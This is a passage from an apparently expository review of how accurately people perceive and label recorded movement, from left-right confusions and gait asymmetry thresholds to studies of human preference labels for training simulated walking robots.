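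Self-ratings are also a poor guide to who will make mistakes. In each of 180 trials, Thaler and colleagues had 108 people walk to one of four positions around a life-sized medical mannequin and touch a body part, such as its left knee. Neither self-ratings nor Bergen test results predicted people's errors in a statistical model that included both, along with other measures. The model explained only 3.6% of the variation in errors, no more than chance could produce. On their own, errors on the Bergen test correlated weakly (0.26) with errors on the mannequin. Participants made few errors, partly because the spoken commands were slow enough to give them time to think, and rare errors are hard to predict.

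Other studies mostly agree. Tagami and Imaizumi found that most of their questionnaire scores were unrelated to performance. An article from the broadcaster SBS describes an experiment in which 234 medical students judged left and right amid the noise of a hospital ward. The noise alone impaired some students, questions from the experimenters impaired them more, and many misjudged their own ability. Self-reports can still be informative. Of the people van der Ham and colleagues questioned, 42.9% said that they use a hand to work out left and right, for example by thinking of the one they write with. On the Bergen test, these people lost more accuracy than others when the figure faced them. To find out which evaluators confuse left and right, a project would do better to test them on its own clips than to ask them.

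### Left and right in recorded movement

People who label recordings for work or research make the same kinds of error. *SOMA* (2026) tests how well people and software understand video from a camera worn by the person acting. Five annotators correctly identified the hand in use 92.7% of the time when it was the left and 89.8% when it was the right. Viewers of such video share the actor's viewpoint and don't have to mentally rotate the body, so their errors must have other causes, such as haste or a hand that leaves the picture.

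Careful procedures can produce high agreement. For *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), 18 trained annotators refined descriptions of limb movements in video, including whether the person used the left hand, the right hand or both. Over three rounds of checking, they agreed on 94.2% of their annotations, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, although these figures also cover details other than which hand was used. In most of the disputed cases, an arm pointed almost straight at the camera or the person's body hid one of their limbs. The annotators settled these cases by zooming in on several frames and taking a vote.

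Workers who mark joints on pictures of people sometimes swap left and right. For *Fine-Grained Classification of Pedestrians in Video* (2016), three workers marked each joint, and the worst disagreements tended to come from these swaps. *ACMo* (2025) reports left–right errors in HumanML3D, a collection of recorded human movements with written descriptions. One cause is ambiguous wording. As *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation* (2026) explains, "left" may mean the left of the person in the picture or the left of the person looking at it. *PoseFix* (2023) dealt with this by telling annotators to use the subject's own left and right. If the instructions don't specify whose left is meant, an evaluator who sees the robot clearly can still fail at the third step.

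### When dots face two ways

The Bergen drawings make clear which way the figure is turned, but a moving figure may not. To study what movement alone conveys, psychologists use point-light displays, which reduce a person to about a dozen dots at the head and main joints. A still frame looks like scattered dots, but once the dots move, people readily see a person and can often tell the person's sex, mood and intention.

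If a point-light walker is drawn without perspective and no dot hides another, the picture contains no information about depth. The same moving dots then fit both a body walking toward the viewer and one facing away. Which way the viewer thinks the figure is facing also determines which limbs they see as left and right. A wrist dot on the left of the picture is the right wrist if the figure faces the viewer and the left wrist if it faces away.

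In earlier experiments, observers saw the figure as facing them rather than facing away in about 70–80% of cases, according to Schouten, Davila and Verfaillie (2013), in *Further Explorations of the Facing Bias in Biological Motion Perception*. The cause of this facing bias is unclear. One proposal is that the visual system is biased toward seeing an approach because mistaking someone who approaches for someone who retreats is the more serious error. The figure itself also affects the judgment, since small changes in its proportions can look like perspective.

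Schouten and colleagues measured how much perspective it takes to overcome the bias. They showed 22 observers a walker at 13 levels of perspective, 40 times each, changing only the positions and movements of the dots. The observers picked up the cue easily, but as a group they saw the walker facing toward them and away from them equally often only when the perspective matched a view from behind, at a distance of four to six times the walker's height. Individuals differed greatly. For some, even the strongest perspective was not enough to make the figure appear to face away, and one person responded to the cue in reverse without having confused the keys.

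Ordinary video shows shading, overlap and often a face, so people evaluating a filmed robot will seldom encounter the full ambiguity. It is more likely with simulated bodies that appear as stick figures, silhouettes or smooth shapes with no obvious front.

### Forward or backward

When a body has no clear front, viewers can guess which way it faces from its direction of travel, because most things move forward. That guess is wrong if the body is backing up. *Perceiving the Direction of Articulatory Motion in Point-Light Actions* (Davila, Schouten and Verfaillie, 2014) tested how well people distinguish forward from backward movement by the motion of the limbs alone. The point-light figures stayed in one place, as if on a treadmill, and the backward movement was made by playing the recording in reverse. Fourteen students took part in each experiment. They watched each clip for 4.5 seconds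 and were told after answering whether they were correct.

The table gives d′ for telling forward from backward. The four viewpoint columns average over clips showing the full body, only the upper part or only the lower part. The last three columns average over the four viewpoints. In hand walking, the person walks upside down on their hands.

| Action | Head-on | 60° from profile | 30° from profile | Profile | Full body | Arms only | Legs only |
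|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walking | 1.77 | 2.24 | 2.34 | 2.25 | 3.20 | 0.28 | 2.97 |
| Crawling | 0.74 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 3.25 | similar | similar | similar |
| Hand walking | 0.83 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.58 | 2.51 | 0.47 |
| Rowing | 1.46 | 2.06 | 2.07 | 1.90 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 0.12 |

Observers relied on the limbs that propel the body. When they could see only a walker's arms or a rower's legs, they did barely better than guessing. The head-on view was the worst for every action because the limbs swing mainly toward and away from the camera, and a flat picture shows little of that movement. For crawling, d′ was 0.74 from one camera position and 3.25 from another, which correspond to about 64% and 95% correct for an unbiased observer judging single clips.

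Viewing the agent from the front impaired judgments of walking much less. With only ten clips in each direction per condition, the highest d′ the experiment could register was roughly 3.3. Students averaged 3.20 for the full walking body across all viewpoints, so they must have judged it well even from the front. A camera facing the agent therefore causes much more trouble for some movements than for others. Students also tended to answer "forward" when rowers appeared head-on, which suggests that people assume the usual direction when they can't see the direction clearly.

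### A lean toward the right hand

People also have expectations about which hand a figure is using. In *Inversion Reveals Perceptual Asymmetries in the Configural Processing of Human Body*, Marzoli, Lucafò and colleagues (2017) showed 31 people black silhouettes of figures drinking, smoking or waving a flag with one hand. Each silhouette could be seen as a front or a back view. Participants said only "front" or "back", and the experimenters worked out which hand that answer implied. They also showed the mirror image of every picture, so a general habit of answering "front" would produce equal numbers of right-handed and left-handed figures. Two further tasks used point-light actions and a rotating silhouette.

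Over the three tasks, participants saw the figures as right-handed 56.4% of the time. When the pictures were upside down, the share fell to 50.7%, indistinguishable from an even split. Marzoli and colleagues suggest that people's mental picture of an upright body includes a stronger right hand, though people may simply have more experience of upright bodies. The bias toward seeing right-handers is small compared with the facing bias, and 56.4% is far below the actual share of right-handers in the population, about 90%.

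People's bias toward answering "right" also seems to fade when the picture is clear. The annotators in *SOMA* were slightly more accurate on left hands than on right ones, as were Kuroki and Fukui's students. Right-handers in Constant and Mellet's study did equally well on both. Video models show a much stronger bias. Across the 37 models in *SOMA*, average accuracy was 78.8% when the right hand was correct and 44.3% when the left was, probably because right-handed actions dominate the training data. For the handover, where the left hand is correct, replacing the human evaluator with one of these models could introduce a bias that people scarcely show.

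### The handover from three camera positions

A front view shows both of the robot's arms. The mechanic stands with their back to the camera, so the evaluator's left and right match the mechanic's and are the opposite of the robot's. If results from the quick version of the Bergen test carry over to robots, evaluators would name the wrong hand about one time in eight. The arm also reaches toward the camera, one of the cases that trained annotators found difficult.

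When the robot is seen from behind, its left is the evaluator's left, and errors on the drawings fell to about one in twenty. But the robot's trunk may hide the screwdriver, and perhaps the hand.

In a side view, one of the robot's arms is nearer the camera than the other. The near arm is its left if the robot faces the left edge of the picture and its right if it faces the right edge. The body may hide the far arm. A side view is good for judging whether the robot moves forward or backward, but to tell which hand it used, an evaluator has to combine the direction it faces with the depth of the arm. None of the studies above measured how often people get this right.

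These estimates change if the clips show only a silhouette. In a left-handed handover filmed from behind, the moving arm is on the left of the picture. An evaluator who sees the silhouette as facing them will take it for the right arm, and the bias toward seeing actions as right-handed makes this error more likely. If the handover is filmed from the front, the bias toward seeing silhouettes as facing the viewer helps evaluators identify the correct arm, but the right-hand bias still makes errors more likely.

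### Which mistakes average out

Suppose evaluators watch the front view and judge the hand correctly in 88% of clips, with independent mistakes. If they misjudge one clip of a pair, they see the same hand twice and have to guess. If they misjudge both, they choose the wrong clip. Overall, 88% of the preference labels are correct, and a majority vote among five evaluators would be correct for almost 99% of the pairs. Lapses of attention, mix-ups between "left" and "right", and occasional failures of mental rotation are mistakes of this kind, as long as they affect different people on different clips.

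Suppose the clips are silhouettes filmed from behind, and each evaluator has a 75% chance of seeing the robot as facing them in both clips. Evaluators who see it that way see a right hand in clip A and a left hand in clip B, so they choose B even when they judge carefully. Three quarters of the labels are wrong, and collecting more labels per pair makes the majority vote worse, with five people getting about 90% of the pairs wrong.

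A consistent bias toward seeing the right hand does less harm than a mistake about which way the body faces. Like a habit of answering "yes", the bias affects both clips equally, so it cancels out when an evaluator compares them. A mistake about facing swaps the left and right hands in both clips, which reverses the comparison. An evaluator who takes "left hand" to mean the hand on the left of the picture will label every pair correctly when the body is seen from behind and reverse every pair when it is seen from the front, and would probably report no difficulty with either view.

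## How small a difference in movement people notice

Most differences between clips are matters of degree, unlike the choice of hand. For example, one robot might take slightly uneven steps or let go of the screwdriver a moment too soon. Evaluators notice larger differences more easily, and for some movements researchers have measured how large a difference must be before people notice it.

### Measuring a threshold

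Researchers usually change one property of a movement in fixed steps, hold the rest constant, and show people each version many times in a mixed order. People notice larger changes more often. Researchers fit a curve to the responses and read the threshold from it.

De'Sperati and Baud Bovy (2017), in *Low perceptual sensitivity to altered video speed in viewing a soccer match*, measured how well people judge the speed of a video. They showed 100 students 56 short segments of a soccer match at seven speeds, from 15% slower than normal to 15% faster. The students said whether each segment was too fast or too slow, without a reference version to compare it with. The smallest difference they could reliably notice was about 9% of the normal speed.

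The students did much worse when nobody had told them to pay attention to speed. In an earlier session, they had watched ten minutes of the match, expecting questions about the game. For 100 of the viewers, the video ran 4% or 12% too slow or too fast. None of them mentioned its speed when asked whether they had noticed anything strange, even when the question referred to motion. When they had to choose between "too fast" and "too slow", their threshold was about 18%, although the data were compatible with anything from 10% to 73%. An evaluator told only to pick the better handover is in a similar position.

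### Uneven steps in a simulated walker

The most direct evidence about walking comes from *Perception of gait patterns that deviate from normal and symmetric biped locomotion* (Handžić and Reed, 2015). Handžić and Reed used a computer model because a person can't lengthen one step by exactly 5% and leave everything else unchanged. The model, called a passive dynamic walker, is a pair of jointed legs that walks down a gentle slope, powered only by gravity. The researchers changed the settings of one leg to produce gaits that were uneven by a known amount. They drew the legs from the waist down as a side-view silhouette with human proportions, added feet that moved like a real walker's, and rotated the picture so that the ground looked level.

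The study used videos of 23 altered gaits, a symmetrical simulation and a healthy person's real walk. Visitors to a website watched the videos one at a time, for as long as they liked, and rated each on two seven-point scales, one for how normal and unimpaired the gait appeared and one for how eerie it was. The 33 raters included in the analysis gave the symmetrical simulation and the real walk the same median score for normality, 6 out of 7, so the simulation was a reasonable baseline.

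Handžić and Reed defined asymmetry as

asymmetry = |L − R| / ((L + R)/2)

where L and R are the values for the left and right legs. The formula divides the difference between the legs by their average. Suppose a robot's steps average 60 cm. At 5% asymmetry they differ by 3 cm, so the left step might be 61.5 cm and the right 58.5 cm. At 13% they differ by 7.8 cm, which gives steps of 63.9 cm and 56.1 cm. Raters did not score the gait with 5% asymmetry as more impaired than the symmetrical one, but they did so at 13%. The level at which scores begin to fall must lie somewhere in between, where Handžić and Reed tested nothing.

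The results were the same for swing time, which is how long each foot is off the ground during a step. If a robot's swing time averages 0.4 seconds, a 5% asymmetry is 0.02 seconds, less than one frame of ordinary video at 30 frames per second. A 13% asymmetry is about 0.05 seconds.

Raters also accepted a cadence, or number of steps per minute, that was 25% below or above normal. They noticed a change of 50%, but their median scores stayed near the normal end of the scale. They were much stricter about the shape of the legs. When one knee was higher than the other, scores fell even at the smallest differences tested, 22% and 26%, although the steps were symmetrical.

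These results show what people regard as impaired, not what they can see. A rater might notice that one step is longer and still consider the walk normal, since most healthy people are slightly asymmetrical. Raters also had to compare each video with their own idea of walking, and they might have detected smaller differences if two walkers had appeared side by side. Most videos received only a few dozen ratings, too few to rule out a small effect at 5%. The study gives good evidence that people tolerate a 3 cm difference between steps, but not that they fail to see it.

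### When one difference hides another

Raters accepted a simulated walker with a 5% asymmetry in either step length or swing time, but found it moderately abnormal when it had both. Larger asymmetries did not add up in this way. Raters judged a walker with 13% asymmetry in both to be about as impaired as one with 13% in step length alone, and less impaired than one with 13% in swing time alone. Handžić and Reed conclude that people notice uneven timing more than uneven distance, but the difference in impairment ratings between the two gaits with a single 13% asymmetry could easily have been due to chance.

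One change can also make another harder to notice. Handžić and Reed added resistance to the right knee, which makes a person walk as some people do after a stroke, and raters saw the gait as impaired. When they also made the lower part of that leg heavier, by 40% on the asymmetry formula, the ratings no longer differed reliably from those for normal walking, even though the knee still resisted bending and the legs still differed by 12% in step length and 9% in swing time. With more weight, at 100% asymmetry, the steps were equal in length, but swing times differed by 13% and raters again saw the gait as impaired.

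An obvious fault can also distract people from another. Racewalkers must keep visible contact with the ground and land on a straight leg. In *Assessment of IAAF Racewalk Judges' Ability to Detect Legal and Non-legal Technique* (Hanley, Tucker and Bissas, 2019), 85 people, most of them qualified judges, watched videos of 20 racewalkers whose steps had been measured. One athlete landed with a bent knee and also spent longer in the air than anyone else. All the judges with the highest qualification noticed the loss of contact, but relatively few people reported the bent knee. Hanley and colleagues suggest that once the judges had seen one clear fault, they did not worry about the other. Evaluators comparing clips have the same reason to stop looking, since one clear fault is often enough to decide which clip is better.

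### Checking expert eyes against sensors

Veterinarians diagnose lameness partly by watching a horse trot. A horse with a sore leg puts less weight on it, so its head, shoulders or hips rise and fall unevenly. Sensors can measure the same movement, so researchers can check the experts' judgments against the measurements.

In *Investigation of Thresholds for Asymmetry Indices to Represent the Visual Assessment* (2022), Macaire, Hanne-Poujade and colleagues attached sensors to 224 horses trotting in a straight line, and one of five specialists assessed each horse. They looked for the level of asymmetry that best separated the horses the specialists called lame from those they called sound. For the front legs, the best measure was how far the withers, the ridge between the shoulder blades, rose after each step. The cutoffs were left-right differences of 10% of the withers' range of movement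 for lameness in the left leg and 7% for the right. These cutoffs correctly identified about 85% of the lame horses and about 90% of the sound ones. For the hind legs, the best cutoffs for the rise of the pelvis were 7% on the left and 18% on the right.

The percentages have a different denominator from those for the simulated walker, so they can't be compared directly. They also show the asymmetry at which specialists' verdicts change, which may be well above the smallest asymmetry specialists can see. Horses with the mildest grade of lameness, which would have been the hardest to classify, were left out. Even so, the specialists were clearly responding to real differences in movement. *Visual lameness assessment in comparison to quantitative gait analysis data in horses* (Hardeman, Egenvall and colleagues, 2022) also found that veterinarians' assessments correlated well with sensor measurements,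 with only small differences between watching live and on video.

Experts agree much less about subtle cases. *Rater agreement of visual lameness assessment in horses during lungeing* (Hammarberg, Egenvall and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier study in which experienced clinicians watched horses trot in a straight line. The clinicians agreed on whether a leg was lame in 93% of cases when the lameness was clear, but in only 62% when it was mild.

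Hammarberg and colleagues asked 86 veterinarians to watch 20-second videos of horses trotting in a circle, as many times as they liked, and say which leg they would examine first, if any. Their agreement with each other was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.31). They were not very consistent with themselves either. When they saw the same video again, their median agreement with their own earlier answer was 0.57 on a similar scale.

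For eight videos, the researchers knew the correct answer because they had made one leg temporarily sore by pressing on the sole of the hoof. Between 72% and 88% of the veterinarians chose correctly when the sore leg was a front leg, compared with between 22% and 69% when it was a hind leg. In each of two videos of the same horse, about two thirds chose the left front leg when the sore leg was the left hind. A horse with a sore hind leg also moves its head differently, which can look like lameness in a front leg.

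Camera position affects these judgments too. For *Effect of video angle on detection of induced front limb lameness* (2024), Valle, Brown and colleagues filmed six horses from nine positions, before and after making a front leg sore. Three specialists agreed best overall when the horse trotted straight toward the camera. With so few horses and observers, the ranking of the other positions is uncertain. A head-on view is the worst for telling forward from backward movement, but it makes sense here because it clearly shows the head moving up and down.

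### How turning changes the threshold

A healthy horse moves unevenly on a circle because it leans into the turn. Macaire, Hanne-Poujade and colleagues therefore studied 31 sound horses and 127 with a lame front leg to look for new asymmetry cutoffs for horses on circles (*Asymmetry Thresholds Reflecting the Visual Assessment of Forelimb Lameness on Circles*, 2023).

On a straight line, the cutoff for the rise of the head was 36% for lameness in the left leg and 24% for the right. On a circle, it increased to 49% when the lame leg was on the inside. When the lame leg was on the outside, the cutoff fell to zero for the right leg. For the left leg, it was 7% in the opposite direction, which would normally suggest lameness on the right.

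This is because turning and lameness both affect how the head moves. A sound horse on a circle moves its head less while its inside front leg is on the ground. Lameness in the outside leg has the opposite effect, so the two can cancel out. A horse whose head moves evenly on a circle may therefore be lame, and someone who looks only for unevenness would miss the lameness. Turning affected the withers less, and their cutoffs for an outside leg changed by only five or six percentage points. Evaluators who watch a legged robot turn face a similar problem, since some unevenness is expected and its absence could be a fault.

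### What expertise improves

Practice with feedback can produce rapid improvement. In *Effect of gamified perceptual learning on visual detection and discrimination skills*, Starke, Miles and colleagues trained 36 veterinary students on animated horses, some symmetrical and others with a known asymmetry of 10% to 70%. The training used an adaptive staircase, in which students began with the most obvious lameness, moved to a smaller asymmetry after four correct answers in a row, and went back a level after two mistakes.

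Before training, 8% of the students identified a horse's lame front leg at 20% asymmetry. After an average of about 20 minutes of training with a game, 81% could pass the level with that asymmetry. The true improvement is probably smaller, because students could retry a level but not the initial test. With realistic hind-leg movements, the share who succeeded rose only from 27% to 33%, which was not a reliable difference. A trotting horse's pelvis rotates as well as rising and falling, which makes the relevant movement harder to pick out.

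In a final test with the horses in random order, students detected front-leg lameness half the time when the asymmetry was 13%. Identifying the lame leg was much harder, and they did so correctly in at least 80% of horses only when the asymmetry reached 30% for front legs and 50% for hind legs. An evaluator may likewise see that a robot is limping but not know on which side.

The students also called 18% of the symmetrical horses lame when judging front legs and 61% when judging hind legs. Their sensitivity (d′), which accounts for these false alarms, was around 2 for front legs and below 1 for hind legs. Starke and colleagues found that the trained students did about as well as experienced practitioners who had judged the same animations.

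Years of practice seem to help less than one might expect. In *Reliability of equine visual lameness classification as a function of expertise*, Starke and Oosterlinck (2019) tested people attending a veterinary seminar. Neither years of experience nor usual caseload made a significant difference to their accuracy, except in one comparison involving very obvious lameness. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. In the study by Hammarberg and colleagues, more experienced veterinarians agreed with each other more than less experienced ones did (kappa 0.38 versus 0.25), but this doesn't show that they were right more often.

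Training in physical therapy also helps somewhat in judging how abnormal a walk is. Lee, Pacheco and colleagues (2020), in *Perceiving amputee gait from biological motion*, blended an amputee's walk with another person's in steps of 20%, and showed all six versions together as moving dots. Ten therapists, ten physical therapy students and ten novices ranked them from most to least abnormal. The therapists and students did equally well, and better than the novices. The therapists may have had an advantage with one amputee whose walk was close to normal but asymmetrical.

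In most cases, people placed the most abnormal version correctly more often than the versions close to normal. Lee and colleagues infer that equal changes become harder to see as a walk approaches normal, which would make an agent's last improvements the hardest to judge. However, the most abnormal version was at the end of the ranking, so it had only one neighbor to be confused with.

The racewalking study is the clearest example of expertise helping with some judgments more than others. The best-qualified judges were good at telling bent knees from straight ones, while people without qualifications could hardly do it. But all groups did about equally well at noticing when both feet left the ground. The main exception was an athlete who was in the air for about 0.055 seconds, which roughly half of the judges in the top two levels noticed, compared with less than a third of everyone else.

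### Brief contacts and the order of events

Racewalkers often leave the ground for a few hundredths of a second. When this lasted less than 0.033 seconds, fewer than one viewer in eight reported it, and when it lasted 0.060 seconds or more, over 85% did. The curve that Hanley and colleagues fitted reaches 50% at about 0.054 seconds. They attribute the limit to the human visual system, but the video may have contributed. At 50 frames per second, a flight of 0.033 seconds fills only one or two frames, and viewers couldn't pause or slow the clips. Every athlete left the ground at least briefly, so the study couldn't measure how often people would report a loss of contact that never happened.

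People can respond to a contact error without estimating its size. For example, animated characters' feet sometimes slide along the ground when they should be still. Pražák, Hoyet and O'Sullivan (2011) found in *Perceptual evaluation of footskate cleanup* that viewers always preferred animations in which software had removed the sliding, however much correction this required.

There is much less evidence about whether people notice the order of events, such as whether a robot wipes the screwdriver before or after checking its tip. The closest result is about films. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Now you don’t see me, and now you still don’t see me*, Aditya Upadhyayula and John Henderson found that viewers tend not to notice when a film skips slightly forward or backward. Doing two steps in the wrong order may be easier to notice, because it changes the course of the task instead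 of leaving out or repeating a moment.

The table lists the measurements for each type of distinction. The percentages for size and timing come from different tasks, so they shouldn't be ranked against each other.

| Type | Distinction | Measured result | Who judged what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Left or right hand | About 88% correct from the front with arms uncrossed, 95% from behind | Mainly students, line drawings (van der Ham and colleagues) |
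| Side | Which leg is lame | At least 80% correct from 30% asymmetry (front) or 50% (hind) | Trained students, animated horses (Starke and colleagues) |
| Size | Uneven step length | Not rated as impaired at 5%, rated as impaired at 13% | Website visitors, simulated walker (Handžić and Reed) |
| Size | Uneven rise of the head | Noticed half the time at 13% | Trained students, animated horses (Starke and colleagues) |
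| Size | Hand stopping short of its target | No threshold in these studies | None |
| Timing | Uneven swing time | Not rated as impaired at 5%, rated as impaired at 13% | Website visitors, simulated walker (Handžić and Reed) |
| Timing | Faster or slower cadence | Accepted at 25%, noticed at 50% | Website visitors, simulated walker (Handžić and Reed) |
| Timing | Speed of the whole video | Threshold of 9% when attending to speed, about 18% otherwise | Students, soccer match (de’Sperati and Baud Bovy) |
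| Order | Two steps of a task exchanged | No detection rate or threshold in these studies | None |
| Contact | Both feet off the ground | Under 12.5% noticed below 0.033 s, over 85% from 0.060 s | Judges and others, racewalking videos (Hanley and colleagues) |
| Contact | Feet sliding on the ground | Corrected version always preferred | Viewers of animated characters (Pražák and colleagues) |

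## How accurately people label videos of agents

Experiments with horses, racewalkers and simulated legs show roughly what people can see, but people training an agent need to know how often evaluators label clips of that agent correctly. Researchers have seldom measured this. Doing so requires a known reward to check the labels against and enough money to pay many evaluators. Most robotics researchers who study preferences use a scripted labeler because human labels cost too much, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026).

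### Fifty people for every pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran the largest check of human labels against a known reward. They paid 2,033 people in 46 countries to compare clips of a simulated two-legged walker. In separate training runs, the walker had to learn to stand, walk or run. Every 20,000 training steps, a program picked 200 pairs of clips, and 50 people labeled each pair. The labelers read a description of the goal, watched both clips side by side, and then picked the better one, called it a tie or answered "cannot tell". They gave about 280,000 answers in total.

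Metcalf and colleagues used the most common answer as the label and dropped pairs where that answer was "cannot tell", never more than 27 of the 200. They stopped collecting labels after ten rounds, at step 190,000, and continued training to step 500,000. For comparison, they trained other policies with a scripted labeler that used the task's own reward function.

In the first round the walker had not started learning any of the tasks, so people judged the same, mostly random movements three times, once for each goal. Their labels matched the scripted ones for 71% of pairs when the goal was standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. These figures probably understate people's accuracy, because people often declared ties and the scripted labels never included them, so every tie counted as a mismatch. Each figure is also uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, because only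 173 pairs were usable.

The table compares policies trained on human labels with policies trained on scripted labels. A score of 1 means a policy earned as much reward as one trained directly on the true reward function for the same number of steps.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-round labels that matched the scripted ones | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after one round, human / scripted | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
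| Average score up to step 190,000, human / scripted | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average score after feedback stopped, human / scripted | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After one round, human labels produced better policies than scripted labels. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties helped, since the scripted labeler had to pick a winner even when both movements were useless. For running, human and scripted labels matched least often, yet the resulting policies were almost equally good, so the match rate is a poor guide to how good a policy will be.

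Agreement among evaluators is not a reliable guide to label accuracy either. Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. With only two possible answers and equally hard pairs, this would mean that the share choosing the more popular answer rose from about 66% to 84%. But once feedback stopped, the policies trained on human labels fell behind on all three tasks, most of all on standing.

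Metcalf and colleagues also trained policies on only the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement. These policies scored 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for policies trained on 100 pairs chosen at random. There was no clear difference on running. The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst policies on every task. So disagreement indicates poor labels, but discarding every disputed pair also discards useful information.

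The "walk" that people trained turned out to be a run, because both of the walker's feet are off the ground at one point in the stride. Metcalf and colleagues could not tell whether the same was true of the "run", so people may have trained each gait under the other's name. They may also have missed the moment of flight, as most viewers in the racewalking study did when it was very brief, or seen it and not minded. Mu and colleagues told people judging the same walker's running to consider an upright body first and speed second, and did not mention the feet.

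### Why the human-trained policies fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people become less able to guide a policy as its behavior approaches the goal, because the remaining differences are harder to judge. The walking results fit this conclusion, since human and scripted labels matched less often in the last two rounds. The standing results fit less well, because standing had the largest final gap even though ties became steadily rarer and human labels matched the scripted ones slightly more often toward the end.

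The number of evaluators also limits how much of the gap missed differences can explain. If each of 50 people had only a 66% chance of picking the better clip and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. Missed differences could therefore cause the gap only if most people missed the same ones, or if the clips were so alike that the whole crowd was guessing or calling ties.

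People may instead have wanted something that the reward function did not measure. The same function produced both the scripted labels and the scores in the table, which gives the scripted labeler an advantage. If the crowd increasingly agreed on a way of moving that the function scored poorly, kappa would rise while the scores fell behind.

There is some evidence that people and reward functions disagree in this way. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers compare clips, with each clip's return shown above it to help them when they couldn't decide. In some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return, because behavior that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. But this kind of disagreement should have made the two sets of labels match less often over time, and on the standing task they matched slightly more often.

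The timing suggests that the reward model is part of the problem. Policies trained on human and scripted labels performed almost identically until step 190,000 and diverged only afterwards, when the reward models had to score new behavior without new labels. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had seen agents go wrong when they collected all the labels at the beginning. But the reward models trained on scripted labels did much better under the same conditions, so the human labels must have lacked something.

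A plausible explanation is that people miss fine distinctions. If one walker stands straight and another stoops slightly, people may call it a tie, while the scripted labeler still ranks the two. A reward model trained on the human labels would then learn that standing is better than falling, but not that standing straight is better than stooping, so the policy would have no reason to straighten up. This would explain why the standing policies trained on human labels stayed near 0.6 while those trained on scripted labels reached 0.96, though nobody has tested this.

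One way to find out would be to show evaluators the two finished policies side by side. If they prefer the policy trained on scripted labels, the reward model did not capture what they wanted. If they prefer the one trained on human labels, the reward function is a poor measure of standing well. If they see no difference, the missing reward came from something they could not see or did not care about.

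### How accuracy falls as clips become more alike

Mu and colleagues tested whether people make more mistakes when two clips are close in return. The evaluators watched 1.5-second clips and labeled 60 pairs at each of several differences in return. Their labels matched the true returns less often as the difference shrank.

The evaluators were the researchers, so they knew the tasks better than hired contractors would and probably made fewer mistakes, but they also knew what result to expect. With 60 pairs, a match rate of 75% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, so the downward trend is more reliable than any single point on it. *CLARIFY* (2025) used almost the same design, again with its own authors as evaluators.

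*DAPPER* (2025) measured how often people chose wrongly separately from how often they could not choose, a distinction that a match rate does not show. The experimenters set a target for the robot's behavior, counted the policy closer to the target as correct, and let people answer that they could not distinguish the pair. For the most similar policies, people gave this answer about 60% of the time. When they expressed a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference exceeded 0.3 on the study's scale.

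Suppose an evaluator sees no difference in 60% of pairs and labels 80% of the rest correctly. If the evaluator must label every pair and guesses when unsure, 62% of the labels will be correct. This figure understates the evaluator's accuracy on pairs where they see a difference, because most of the labels are guesses. The 58% match for running may also combine fairly accurate judgments with many guesses, which is one reason to let evaluators skip a pair.

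### Why programs tend to choose the hardest pairs

The proof by Mu and colleagues that choosing pairs by disagreement favors nearly equal returns, which people label least accurately, rests on simple assumptions.

Suppose clip A's true return is higher than clip B's by Δ. Each reward model estimates both returns with independent, normally distributed errors that have standard deviation c. The estimated difference is therefore normal, with mean Δ and standard deviation √2 × c. Each model puts its estimated difference into the Bradley–Terry formula to get a probability that A is better. Disagreement is the variance of these probabilities across the models.

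The Bradley–Terry curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. When Δ is near zero, the models' estimates fall on the steep part, so small errors produce very different probabilities. When Δ is large, the estimates fall on the flat part, where every model gives a probability close to one despite errors of the same size. The variance has no exact formula, so Mu and colleagues use an approximation:

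variance ≈ μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/t)

Here t = √(1 + πc²/4), which depends only on the size of the errors, and μ = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/t)), which is roughly the average predicted probability. The product μ(1 − μ) is largest when Δ is zero, where μ is one half, and shrinks as Δ grows. With c = 1, the variance is about 0.063 for two clips of equal return and about 0.022 for clips that differ by 3.

The proof assumes that reward models make errors of the same size on every clip. In practice they probably make larger errors on unfamiliar behavior, so they would also disagree about pairs that are new to them, which may be easy to judge. The result also concerns return rather than appearance, and two clips with equal returns can look completely different, as when one robot falls forward and another backward.

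### Comparing distinct skills

Mu and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by comparing behaviors that are different in kind. Before anyone labels a clip, the agent practices without a task and learns a range of skills. It earns reward for making each skill recognizable from the positions and movements it produces, which pushes the skills apart. A separate model then predicts how much return each skill would earn under the current reward model. For every candidate pair, the program calculates

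(1 + difference in predicted return) × (1 + disagreement between reward models)

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but no difference in predicted return scores 2, and a pair with the maximum of both scores 4. The program shows evaluators the pairs with the highest scores.

The researchers tested the method with a scripted labeler that answered at random when the returns of two whole runs differed by less than 30% of the recent average. On a running task for the two-legged walker, 24% of the pairs selected by the usual method differed by more than this, compared with 46% of those selected using skills. On a running task for a four-legged robot, the share rose only from 25% to 29%. Even with skills, most selected pairs on both tasks were too close for this labeler. In a small test with human labels, people found the skill-based pairs easier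 to tell apart than those chosen by three other methods. The test used 20 labels in each of three runs per method.

This remedy makes the evaluator's work easier, but it does not make small differences easier to see. An agent that has nearly mastered a task has only small faults left, and someone eventually has to compare them. The method also relies on the current reward model to predict which skills differ in value. If that model has not learned that the robot must use its left hand, it will predict the same return for a left-handed and a right-handed handover, and the method will be less likely to show them together.

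### When people contradict the reward

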